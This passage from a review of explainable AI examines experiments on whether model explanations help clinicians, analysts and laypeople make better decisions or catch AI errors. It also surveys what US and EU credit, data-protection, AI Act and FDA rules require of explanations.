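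The neurosurgeons also had less to gain from explanations. They had seen how the model performed on test cases, and they had already almost matched its accuracy with its predictions alone. But room for improvement isn't enough by itself, because the clinicians in 2024 improved little despite having plenty of it.

The experiments' designs make the gains hard to compare. Senoner and colleagues used separate groups, while the melanoma and brain tumour experiments gave the same people both kinds of support. A doctor who has already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, which would hide a benefit, but a second attempt could also improve the answer even if the explanation didn't help. The experiments also differed in task and type of explanation, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

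### Do better ratings mean better decisions?

Experiments with professionals are slow and expensive, so researchers often use people's ratings of explanations or a technical score instead. These measures are useful substitutes only if explanations that score well also lead to better decisions.

User ratings are a poor guide to accuracy in the studies above. The clinicians in the 2024 study became more confident and trusting without becoming significantly more accurate. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment found all three formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed by up to 9.7 points between formats. The neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study rated how well each heatmap agreed with their own judgement, from 0 to 10. In two of the published examples, the average rating was 3.1 for the heatmap of a correct prediction and 4.1 for that of a wrong one.

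*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) collected ratings and comments from six neurosurgeons and used them to design measures of heatmap quality. For example, the doctors expected a heatmap to mark features inside the tumour and to give more weight to the types of scan that matter most for grading. Computing these measures automatically can save doctors' time, but they still estimate only how plausible a heatmap is.

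Technical scores for faithfulness have not reliably predicted better decisions either. Jin and colleagues chose their heatmap method from 16 candidates because it scored highest for truthfulness to the model, yet the heatmaps added almost nothing to the predictions. This result covers only one method, so it can't show whether a less truthful one would have done worse. In a broader 2021 comparison using photographs of objects and dogs, Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen found that automatic scores for heatmaps correlated poorly with how accurately people classified the photographs with a model's help.

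A third shortcut is to test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's output, as the experiments on language models' self-explanations did. An explanation can help someone do this by showing that the model relies on age, without helping them judge whether it should. In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues found that neither results on such tests nor people's trust and preferences predicted how well people performed when making actual decisions.

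### Measuring the purpose directly

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, propose defining an explanation's purpose first and then measuring whether it achieves it. If the purpose is to help engineers improve a model, the measure is how good the model becomes. If the purpose is to help a rejected loan applicant, they suggest

usefulness = average of (whether the applicant follows the advice × how much they benefit)

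Suppose applicants who were refused a loan could get it either by earning £10,000 more or by closing an unused credit card and repaying a small debt. A counterfactual explanation could describe either option, but 5% of applicants would manage the first and 60% the second. If the loan is worth 1 to each applicant, the explanations score 0.05 and 0.60. A common technical measure ranks the first explanation higher because it involves changing only one feature.

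Technical measures can still help predict whether people are willing to follow advice. Kenny and colleagues describe a Japanese experiment in which people were moderately less willing to follow advice that required larger changes, as measured by a mathematical distance. The result doesn't show that distance predicts how much people benefit.

The best explanation also depends on the purpose. In one experiment, 70 healthcare professionals improved a model most when they saw explanations of both its data and its behaviour, and least when they saw explanations of its behaviour alone, including SHAP. In another, people learned to predict blood alcohol levels slightly better with counterfactuals than without explanations (63.6% against 59.0%). Haag's analysis, which covered advice on single cases rather than learning a rule, found no average benefit from counterfactuals.

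Kenny and colleagues also tested whether 14 AI models could stand in for human participants. They ran the models through adapted versions of five human experiments and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. The average rank correlation was 0.65. In the main test of decisions with AI advice, the correlation was positive for all 14 models.

That is limited evidence, because the test ranked only three conditions. Half of the six possible orders give a positive score, so a random ranking would have an even chance of getting one. Kenny and colleagues recommend these simulations as a complement to human experiments. The simulations can't replace testing on people, but they could help a team choose which explanations to test.

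### Testing under working conditions

Even an experiment with professionals can give misleading results if it measures the wrong outcome. Amarasinghe and colleagues worked with three fraud analysts who reviewed past transactions from a large online shop. An earlier experiment with the same analysts had found that explanations improved their accuracy. In that experiment, half the transactions were fraudulent, the analysts had to approve or decline each one, and every mistake counted equally.

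The new experiment used the actual fraud rate of 15% among reviewed transactions and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they would at work. Amarasinghe and colleagues also measured mistakes in money:

share of revenue lost = cost of wrong decisions / revenue if every decision were right

The cost of a mistake depends on its type and the value of the transaction. Approving a stolen card for a $1,000 order costs far more than declining a genuine $20 order, though each counts as one error in an accuracy score. The researchers also included longer-term costs, such as losing a customer.

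The analysts reviewed 500 transactions under each of seven conditions. Some explanations were placebos that listed either randomly chosen features or irrelevant details, such as the seconds in a transaction's time stamp.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Seconds per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 |
| Data and risk score (AI-only support) | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 |
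| Score and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for trees | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter, another attribution method | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 |
| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 |

Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the genuine explanations reduced losses. Analysts did no better with them than with random features, and they worked more slowly than with the score alone. LIME led to the highest accuracy but also the largest loss, so a company that judged explanations only by accuracy would have chosen the one that lost the most money.

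The experiment had only three analysts, so it can't rule out a small benefit and provides little evidence about fraud teams elsewhere. The analysts also saw the data alone first, then the score and finally the explanations, so practice may have affected the later results. Because the researchers changed several things from the earlier experiment, we can't tell which change removed the apparent benefit. A company that wants to know whether explanations help its own analysts would need to repeat the comparison with its own transactions and costs.

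## Do explanations help people notice when the AI is wrong?

A fraud analyst can go wrong by rejecting a sound risk score or by trusting a bad one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which of these mistakes an explanation prevents. Researchers can separate them by counting the AI's right and wrong answers separately:

team accuracy = a × g + (1 − a) × r

Here a is the share of cases the AI gets right, g is how often people agree with it in those cases, and r is *error recovery*, which is how often people reject the AI's wrong answer and give the right one. *Overreliance* is following the AI when it is wrong. In a yes-or-no task, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one, so overreliance is 1 − r. With more options, 1 − r also includes cases where people replace one wrong answer with another.

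Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and doctors accept 90% of its right answers and correct 30% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%. If an explanation persuades them to accept every answer, their accuracy rises to 80%, but they no longer correct any of the model's errors. A trial that reported only accuracy would make the explanation look like a success.

### Logic questions and visual puzzles

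*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured both parts of the formula. In one experiment, 80 science and engineering students each answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test, with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose six questions on which the advice was right and four on which it was wrong, and paid students for each correct answer.

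| What students saw | Agreement when the AI was right | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and the probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The last group's overall accuracy was 72.5% (0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475), 24 points higher than with the prediction alone. About 16 of those points came from following good advice more often and 8 from catching more errors. This was the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%, but these students left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

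This is the clearest case here of explanations improving both kinds of decision, but the groups were small. The 20 students who got explanations had 80 chances to recover from a wrong answer, four each, and did so 38 times, compared with 22 in the prediction-only group. The paper also reports the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one may be a copying error. The prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every option, so its explanations may have helped students partly by discussing the options it didn't choose.

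The results were different for visual puzzles, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel from eight options. In the first of two experiments, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, but did not improve further with the explanation (48.8%). Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

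The second puzzle experiment gave five groups of 20 students different kinds of support. Students without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5% and did not differ significantly from one another. Students with written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. Differences this large among the groups would arise by chance about 5.5% of the time (p = .055), just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

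The groups also got their advice from different models, a flaw that more participants wouldn't fix. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the advice for the group with written explanations, while a network built for such puzzles supplied it for the groups with heatmaps and probabilities. The prediction-only group got half from each. Cohen and colleagues also selected the puzzles separately for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%. One model's mistakes may have been more plausible than the other's.

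### A model biased on purpose

The students faced ordinary mistakes, but a hospital may worry more about a model that makes the same mistake for a whole group of patients. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes.

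Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without help, then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such model, which predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. For the biased model, these highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia.

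| | Accuracy compared with working alone (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with heatmaps than without them (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have helped a little, but even a gain at the top of that interval would have left about a third of the harm. Without heatmaps, one biased prediction lowered accuracy about as much as four predictions from a good model raised it.

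This is an unusually direct test of the hope behind the asthma rule, that experts will spot a bad reason when they see it. The colours were visibly on the bones and not the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Many may not have known what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics. Similarly, in the dog-breed study, only people with both a warning and a suitable explanation rejected the defective network.

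### Missing a large mistake in a readable model

A model that people can read might help more than a vague heatmap. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some people saw the weights, while others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed.

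In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who saw the weights of a two-feature model were best at predicting the model's prices. But they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, and people who saw the weights were worse at correcting the two large mistakes. A repeat with prices scaled down to the American median gave similar results.

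Suppose the model adds $300,000 for each bathroom, to use an invented figure. Someone looking at a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms can confirm that the model correctly added $900,000, but may not ask whether a buyer would pay $600,000 for two extra bathrooms in such a small home. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overload people with information and draw their attention away from the apartment itself. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting both the model's output and the actual prices.

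Rudin's case for readable models rests mostly on faithfulness. This experiment doesn't challenge that, because the weights shown were exactly the ones the model used. The experiment also tested laypeople who each saw a dozen apartments, rather than engineers auditing a model over several weeks. But it is evidence against the idea that showing a faithful rule to whoever uses the model will help them catch its errors.

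### Explanations that persuade

A language model can write a convincing case for almost any answer, so more persuasive explanations might make overreliance worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Some also saw an explanation appear word by word, as in a chatbot, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

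The researchers expected persuasive explanations to lower accuracy, but found no meaningful difference in accuracy between any of the groups. People with explanations did follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but the effects on accuracy partly cancel out. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so if people follow its advice 5 percentage points more often, they gain 3.5 points of accuracy from its right answers and lose 1.5 from its wrong ones. The net gain of 2 points is hard to detect with 40 people in each group. Exploratory analyses also suggested that the more persuasive styles made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

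*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) did find that explanations raised people's accuracy, by about 3 percentage points. The 240 participants, who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, judged whether asking prices were reasonable with advice from GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. The paper describes the gain as an improvement in "appropriate reliance", but uses the term to mean only that people made more correct final decisions.

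| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the AI was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Error recovery | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The extra agreement added 0.75 × 4.7, or 3.5 points, and the lower recovery subtracted 0.25 × 2.3, or 0.6. The fall in recovery could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a rise. Mishra and colleagues say that the explanations did not help people distinguish good advice from bad. Every group also scored below the 75% it would have reached by accepting all the advice.

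Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. When the two agreed, showing them cut error recovery from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the assessments matched, so agreement was no reason for confidence. Both assessments also came from the same model and could easily share a mistake. When the assessments conflicted, showing them had almost no effect on people's decisions.

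### Faulty reasons for an insulin dose

In those experiments the advice was wrong, but doctors may also receive good advice with bad reasons. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared the insulin doses eight clinicians chose for 40 patients with those of an expert panel. On average, the clinicians' doses differed from the panel's by 1.14 units without the AI, 1.01 units when they saw the AI's dose, and 0.89 units when they also saw an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

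For ten cases, the researchers then replaced the explanations with faulty ones, made by shuffling which factor went with which contribution, and didn't tell the clinicians. The benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for the four clinicians with one to three years' experience. This suggests that clinicians read explanations and react to them. It is less clear whether they reacted badly, because the benefit score combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, and losing confidence is a sensible response to a nonsensical explanation. Eight clinicians and ten cases are too few to show much about how often each reaction occurs.

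A more serious problem is that He and colleagues adjusted the genuine explanations to agree with medical knowledge, adding rules after experts reviewed early versions. In one original explanation, a patient's recent insulin and blood sugar readings together lowered the recommended dose. The experts considered this wrong, and after the researchers added a rule, the explanation showed the readings raising the dose. The rules applied to the explanations, not to the model that chose the dose. If that model really had treated the readings in the wrong way, the revised explanation would hide the mistake from the people who could recognise it.

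Explanations can also hinder users when nobody has tampered with them. Nicolson studied sonographers who estimated the age of a fetus with the help of a prototype model, and concluded that explanations can lower trust and performance if they don't match how users make the decision themselves.

### Finding an error in written steps

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) examined whether the layout of an explanation affects how easily people find mistakes in it. Fifty people saw GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. The original solutions all reached the right answer, but the researchers planted a single error in some of them, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, and asked people to find it.

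| Format | Found the planted error | Saw an error in a correct solution | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A reusable template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

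People liked the plan format most but missed over 40% of the errors in it. They did best with plain steps on both measures of checking. These rates are based on small numbers, since each person checked only one problem in the six formats. A false-alarm rate of 7.7% could be two people out of 26, and 20.8% could be five out of 24. The researchers also planted errors in the factual problems for only two of the formats, so the formats weren't tested in quite the same way.

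The researchers had also asked participants to look for errors, which a busy doctor may not do. And a mistake in the written steps doesn't necessarily mean the model's answer is wrong, because the model may not have used those steps to produce it. But the study shows that people can check an explanation very well when each step is short and they already have everything they need to check it.

### When checking is easier than solving

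The leading account of these mixed results is that explanations help people do better than the AI only if they allow people to verify its answer, as Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had argued in 2023 that people verify an answer only when it takes little enough effort. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 could take many attempts, but if an AI explains that 89 × 97 = 8,633, people can check it with a single multiplication. The same check would reveal the error if the AI gave 87 × 97 instead. If the AI explained only that the number "looks like a product of two primes", people would still have to find the factors themselves.

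On this account, the important question about any explanation is what it lets a reader check quickly:

| Task | What the explanation made easy to check | Error recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | Whether each reason fits the text of the question | Higher |
| Visual puzzles | Little, since readers had to match words or colours to shapes | No clear change |
| Apartment prices | The model's arithmetic, but not the market price | Lower for large mistakes |
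| Used-car prices | The car's condition and equipment, but not the market price | No clear change |
| Biased pneumonia model | Whether the model was responding to the lungs | No clear change |

The account fits the first four rows well. It also fits the factory experiment, where the heatmaps gave workers something they could check quickly. The income and course predictions fit too, because no explanation can let someone verify today whether a student will pass.

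The pneumonia result fits less well. Clinicians can easily see when a heatmap is on the bones, but the heatmaps still made little difference. One possible reason is that recovering from an error takes two steps. The clinician has to reject the AI's answer and then find the right one, and a heatmap on the wrong area doesn't help with the second step. But if the clinicians had ignored the biased model completely, they would have scored 73%, as they did alone. They scored lower than that, so many of them must have failed to reject the AI's answer.

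The account also doesn't explain why experts' explanations of the logic questions had so much less effect than ChatGPT-5's. Both kinds were short and in plain language, and readers could check them against the question.

A larger problem is that most of these studies didn't measure how much effort checking took, so an explanation can be labelled hard to check afterwards just because it didn't help. The logic and puzzle experiments also differed in the AI model, the quality of the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. A proper test would keep the task and the advice the same, change only how long the explanation takes to verify, and predict the error recovery in advance. Until someone does this, the account is not established, though it is a good rule of thumb for choosing explanations to test.

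### Reading too much into an easy explanation

An explanation that is easy to read can still be hard to check, and people may infer more from it than it supports. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, four kinds of explanation for models that diagnose diseases. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it gave enough information to assess and one that it didn't, for which the correct answer was "cannot infer from the explanation".

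One explanation ranked features by their overall importance to the model. A ranking like this shows that body mass index matters a lot, but not whether a higher index raises or lowers the predicted risk. Many people still accepted or rejected statements about the direction of this effect.

People understood a chart of the model's decisions best, with 85% judging the first statement correctly, compared with 68% for the importance ranking, 53% for counterfactuals and 50% for a description of the model itself. When the statement went beyond the explanation, people did best with counterfactuals, but even then only 39% realised that they couldn't tell. Guessing among the three possible responses would give about 33%. The chart and the ranking were among the most misleading explanations, even though people found them easiest to understand.

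People who overread an explanation were more confident in their answers than people who recognised its limits. All the explanations in this study were faithful, so better explanation methods would not have prevented these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues suggest putting a note about its limits next to each explanation, such as "this ranking does not show whether a factor raises or lowers your risk", but they didn't test whether this works.

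### Judging first, and other remedies

A simple remedy is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the AI's. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this in their third experiment, people who saw the model's weights corrected its large mistakes better than in the first two. They suggest that people who have already priced an apartment are more likely to have noticed its odd layout, though other differences between the experiments may have contributed. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested a broader set of such measures, which they called cognitive forcing, and found that these reduced overreliance but took more effort.

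Explanations don't always help, even when people make their own judgment first. The 27 students in the first puzzle experiment always answered before seeing the AI's choice, and the explanations still didn't improve their accuracy. When the AI disagreed with them, the least confident students switched to its answer 81.8% of the time, while the most confident students switched 35.9% of the time. Relying on confidence in this way protects people from bad advice only if their confidence is justified.

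Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some people a note saying that an apartment had an unusual layout. For these people, the disadvantage of seeing the model's weights almost disappeared. Software can often detect unusual inputs without explaining the model, though it will miss errors on cases that look normal.

A system can also use the AI's confidence to decide when a person should judge the case. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of using the AI's answer whenever its top option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when the same people decided every case. But on the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so a rule like this would have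 let many of its errors through.

The wording of advice matters too. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to men in a mental health crisis. Without AI, participants showed no significant racial or religious bias. When a biased model recommended the police, clinicians' odds of calling them were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and for Muslim men as for men whose religion wasn't mentioned. When the same model flagged a risk of violence without recommending an action, neither difference was significant.

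The milder wording also weakened the influence of an unbiased model. Its recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.7, while its flag multiplied them by only 1.6. Remedies that make people more sceptical can therefore make their decisions less accurate. If a model is right 80% of the time and a remedy lowers agreement with its correct advice by 5 percentage points, people must correct its errors at a rate more than 20 points higher to make more correct decisions overall. A smaller rise may be enough if following the model's wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting its good advice.

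## What do laws require of explanations, and can current methods supply it?

The clinicians and analysts in those experiments could reject the AI's advice, but a refused loan applicant usually sees only the result. Several laws give the applicant a right to reasons. Other laws cover what a developer must tell the bank or hospital that uses its system, or what evidence a regulator needs. Few regulations define a "sufficient" explanation or specify how to evaluate one, as Ramachandram and colleagues point out, so it helps to ask what each explanation is for.

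To contest a decision, an applicant has to know what counted against them, so that they can correct a mistake or argue that the reason is unfair. To use a system properly, a doctor or loan officer has to know what an output means and when to disregard it. To judge whether a model works, a regulator has to know how often it is right about the people it is meant for. The main rules in three areas serve these purposes unevenly:

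| | Contesting a decision | Using the system properly | Showing that the model works |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Specific reasons for a refusal | – | Validation of scoring systems that use age |
| EU data protection law | How the system used the person's data | – | – |
| EU AI Act | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Instructions that let staff interpret outputs | Accuracy tests, and data suited to the setting |
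| US device regulation | – | Labelling, or a basis that clinicians can review | Test results from the intended patients |

### Refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Under the Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Stating that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is an acceptable reason.

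In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, announced a formal circular confirming that this duty applies to lenders that use complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2022) explained that lenders would not be excused if their model was too opaque for them to identify the reasons. A second circular, CFPB (2023), said that lenders may not tick reasons on the regulator's sample form that don't accurately describe why they refused the applicant.

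The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Its general grounds, as the law firm Krieg DeVault summarised them, were that nobody should rely on guidance that goes beyond the law, and that the Bureau should reissue lawful guidance only if necessary to reduce the burden of compliance.

The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, neither of which has an exception for complex models. Lenders must therefore still give specific and accurate reasons, but applicants can no longer cite the regulator's statement that using an opaque model does not excuse a lender from this duty. The National Consumer Law Center's library entry for the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) directs readers to a paper on the "continued vitality" of the withdrawn documents.

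Regulation B has separate rules on whether a scoring system works. A lender may score an applicant's age only if its system is statistically sound and the lender revalidates it periodically. If the lender buys a system built on data from other lenders' customers, it must validate the system on its own customers once it has enough data. Giving applicants good reasons for a decision doesn't satisfy these rules.

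### Automated decisions in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The agency's role matters because, under an earlier ruling as described by the law firm Arthur Cox, a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score, but that score showed very good credit standing,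 so it could not explain the refusal.

A court in Vienna asked an expert what information CK needed. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide scores calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check this information.

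The Court of Justice held, without adopting that list, that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The duty to explain applies even when the system is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If her real profile differed from the score she received, Dun & Bradstreet also has to explain how it produced the real profile.

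Companies that cite trade secrets must still show the protected information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The CJEU said the main purpose of this right is to let people contest the decision. "Actually applied" in effect requires the explanation to be faithful to the model, and a short account of a complicated model can't be fully faithful. A counterfactual is a good compromise because it can be both short and exactly true, and a court can check it by running the model once with the changed data. But it doesn't explain to the person why the model treats those data as it does.

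### The AI Act and its postponed dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring. Article 13, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a design transparent enough for *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must give the system's accuracy, any known circumstances that could affect it and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups. They must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". On this wording, a developer could comply without providing any attributions.

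Other articles deal with performance. Article 10 requires training and test data to reflect the place and setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. Article 14 requires developers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware that they may rely on it too much.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit assessment (National Law Review, 2026), and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

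Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, entitles a person affected by a decision to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI's role in it and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a model. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it adds most in cases like that of a loan officer who refuses someone after seeing a score.

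It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, and the law firm Steptoe (2026) confirms that the July amendment changes only the dates it specifies. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" have been postponed to December 2027. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before then would probably face the argument that no system yet qualifies.

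### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly asks device makers for evidence that a model works. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is not binding. According to Greenberg Traurig (2025), it recommends that makers document how they validated performance and reduced bias, and that labels explain what the AI does and what its limits are. The FDA also expects validation in representative populations and monitoring after release, according to HLC's *AI as health care*.

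The guidance was still a draft when the FDA put the final version on its list of lower priorities for fiscal 2026. In October 2026, the agency named AI guidance among its priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The FDA treats an explanation of a model's reasoning as desirable but not essential. In joint transparency principles, which the industry site MedDeviceGuide dates to June 2024, the American, Canadian and British regulators ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, its performance and, "when available", its logic.

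Explanations matter much more for software that advises clinicians, because they can determine whether the FDA regulates it as a device. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026) lists four conditions for exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must use ordinary medical information, and must support a clinician's judgement without issuing commands. It must also let clinicians independently review the basis of its advice, including the data, methods, validation and limitations.

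This exemption relies on the clinician to do some of the checking the FDA would otherwise do. That may be optimistic, since heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from the biased pneumonia model. That model analysed images, so the exemption would not cover it, but clinicians could make the same mistake with a list of laboratory results. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the January 2026 revision also dropped a discussion of automation bias, or overreliance, from the test for exemption.

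For devices built on generative AI, the FDA is considering an approach closer to how doctors qualify. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. Makers would first test a device's knowledge, safety and communication on benchmarks, then confirm that it works under clinical conditions. The evidence could range from records of past patients to a randomised trial. Neither stage tests whether anyone can explain what the device does. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper is neither draft guidance nor policy.

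### Which purposes an attribution can serve

Attributions are most useful for contesting a decision. A US lender needs a short list of the factors that lowered a score, and SHAP can produce one for almost any model. Applicants can also use the list to see which of their data to check for mistakes. But an attribution doesn't show what change would reverse the decision. A counterfactual does, so it better fits the explanation the Court of Justice suggested.

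An attribution can show an operator that one prediction rests on something odd, such as a mistyped income. It can't replace the information Article 13 requires about accuracy and the circumstances that reduce it. A loan officer who sees that income contributed 12 points still doesn't know whether the model is less reliable for self-employed people.

An attribution can't show that a model works, because attribution methods produce equally clear explanations for wrong and right predictions. To know how the model performs in the intended population, a regulator needs results from that population.

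### One refused applicant

Suppose a bank has two scorecards that have predicted past defaults equally well, and it approves anyone who scores at least 60. Here u is the percentage of their credit card limit that the applicant is using, and t is their years in their current job:

Model A: score = 80 − 0.5u + 2t

Model B: score = 50 − 0.1u + 6t

One applicant uses 80% of her limit and has been in her job for two years. The average applicant uses 40% and has been in their job for five years.

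| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Her score | 44 | 54 |
| Average applicant's score | 70 | 76 |
| Attribution to card use | −20 | −4 |
| Attribution to time in job | −6 | −18 |
| Card use at which she would pass | 48% | 20% |
| Time in job at which she would pass | 10 years | 3 years |

Both models refuse her, but the main reason is card use in model A and time in her job in model B. In a similar example from Thackshanaramana, two models rate a defendant as high-risk, but one gives the most weight to prior convictions (38%) and the other to age (42%).

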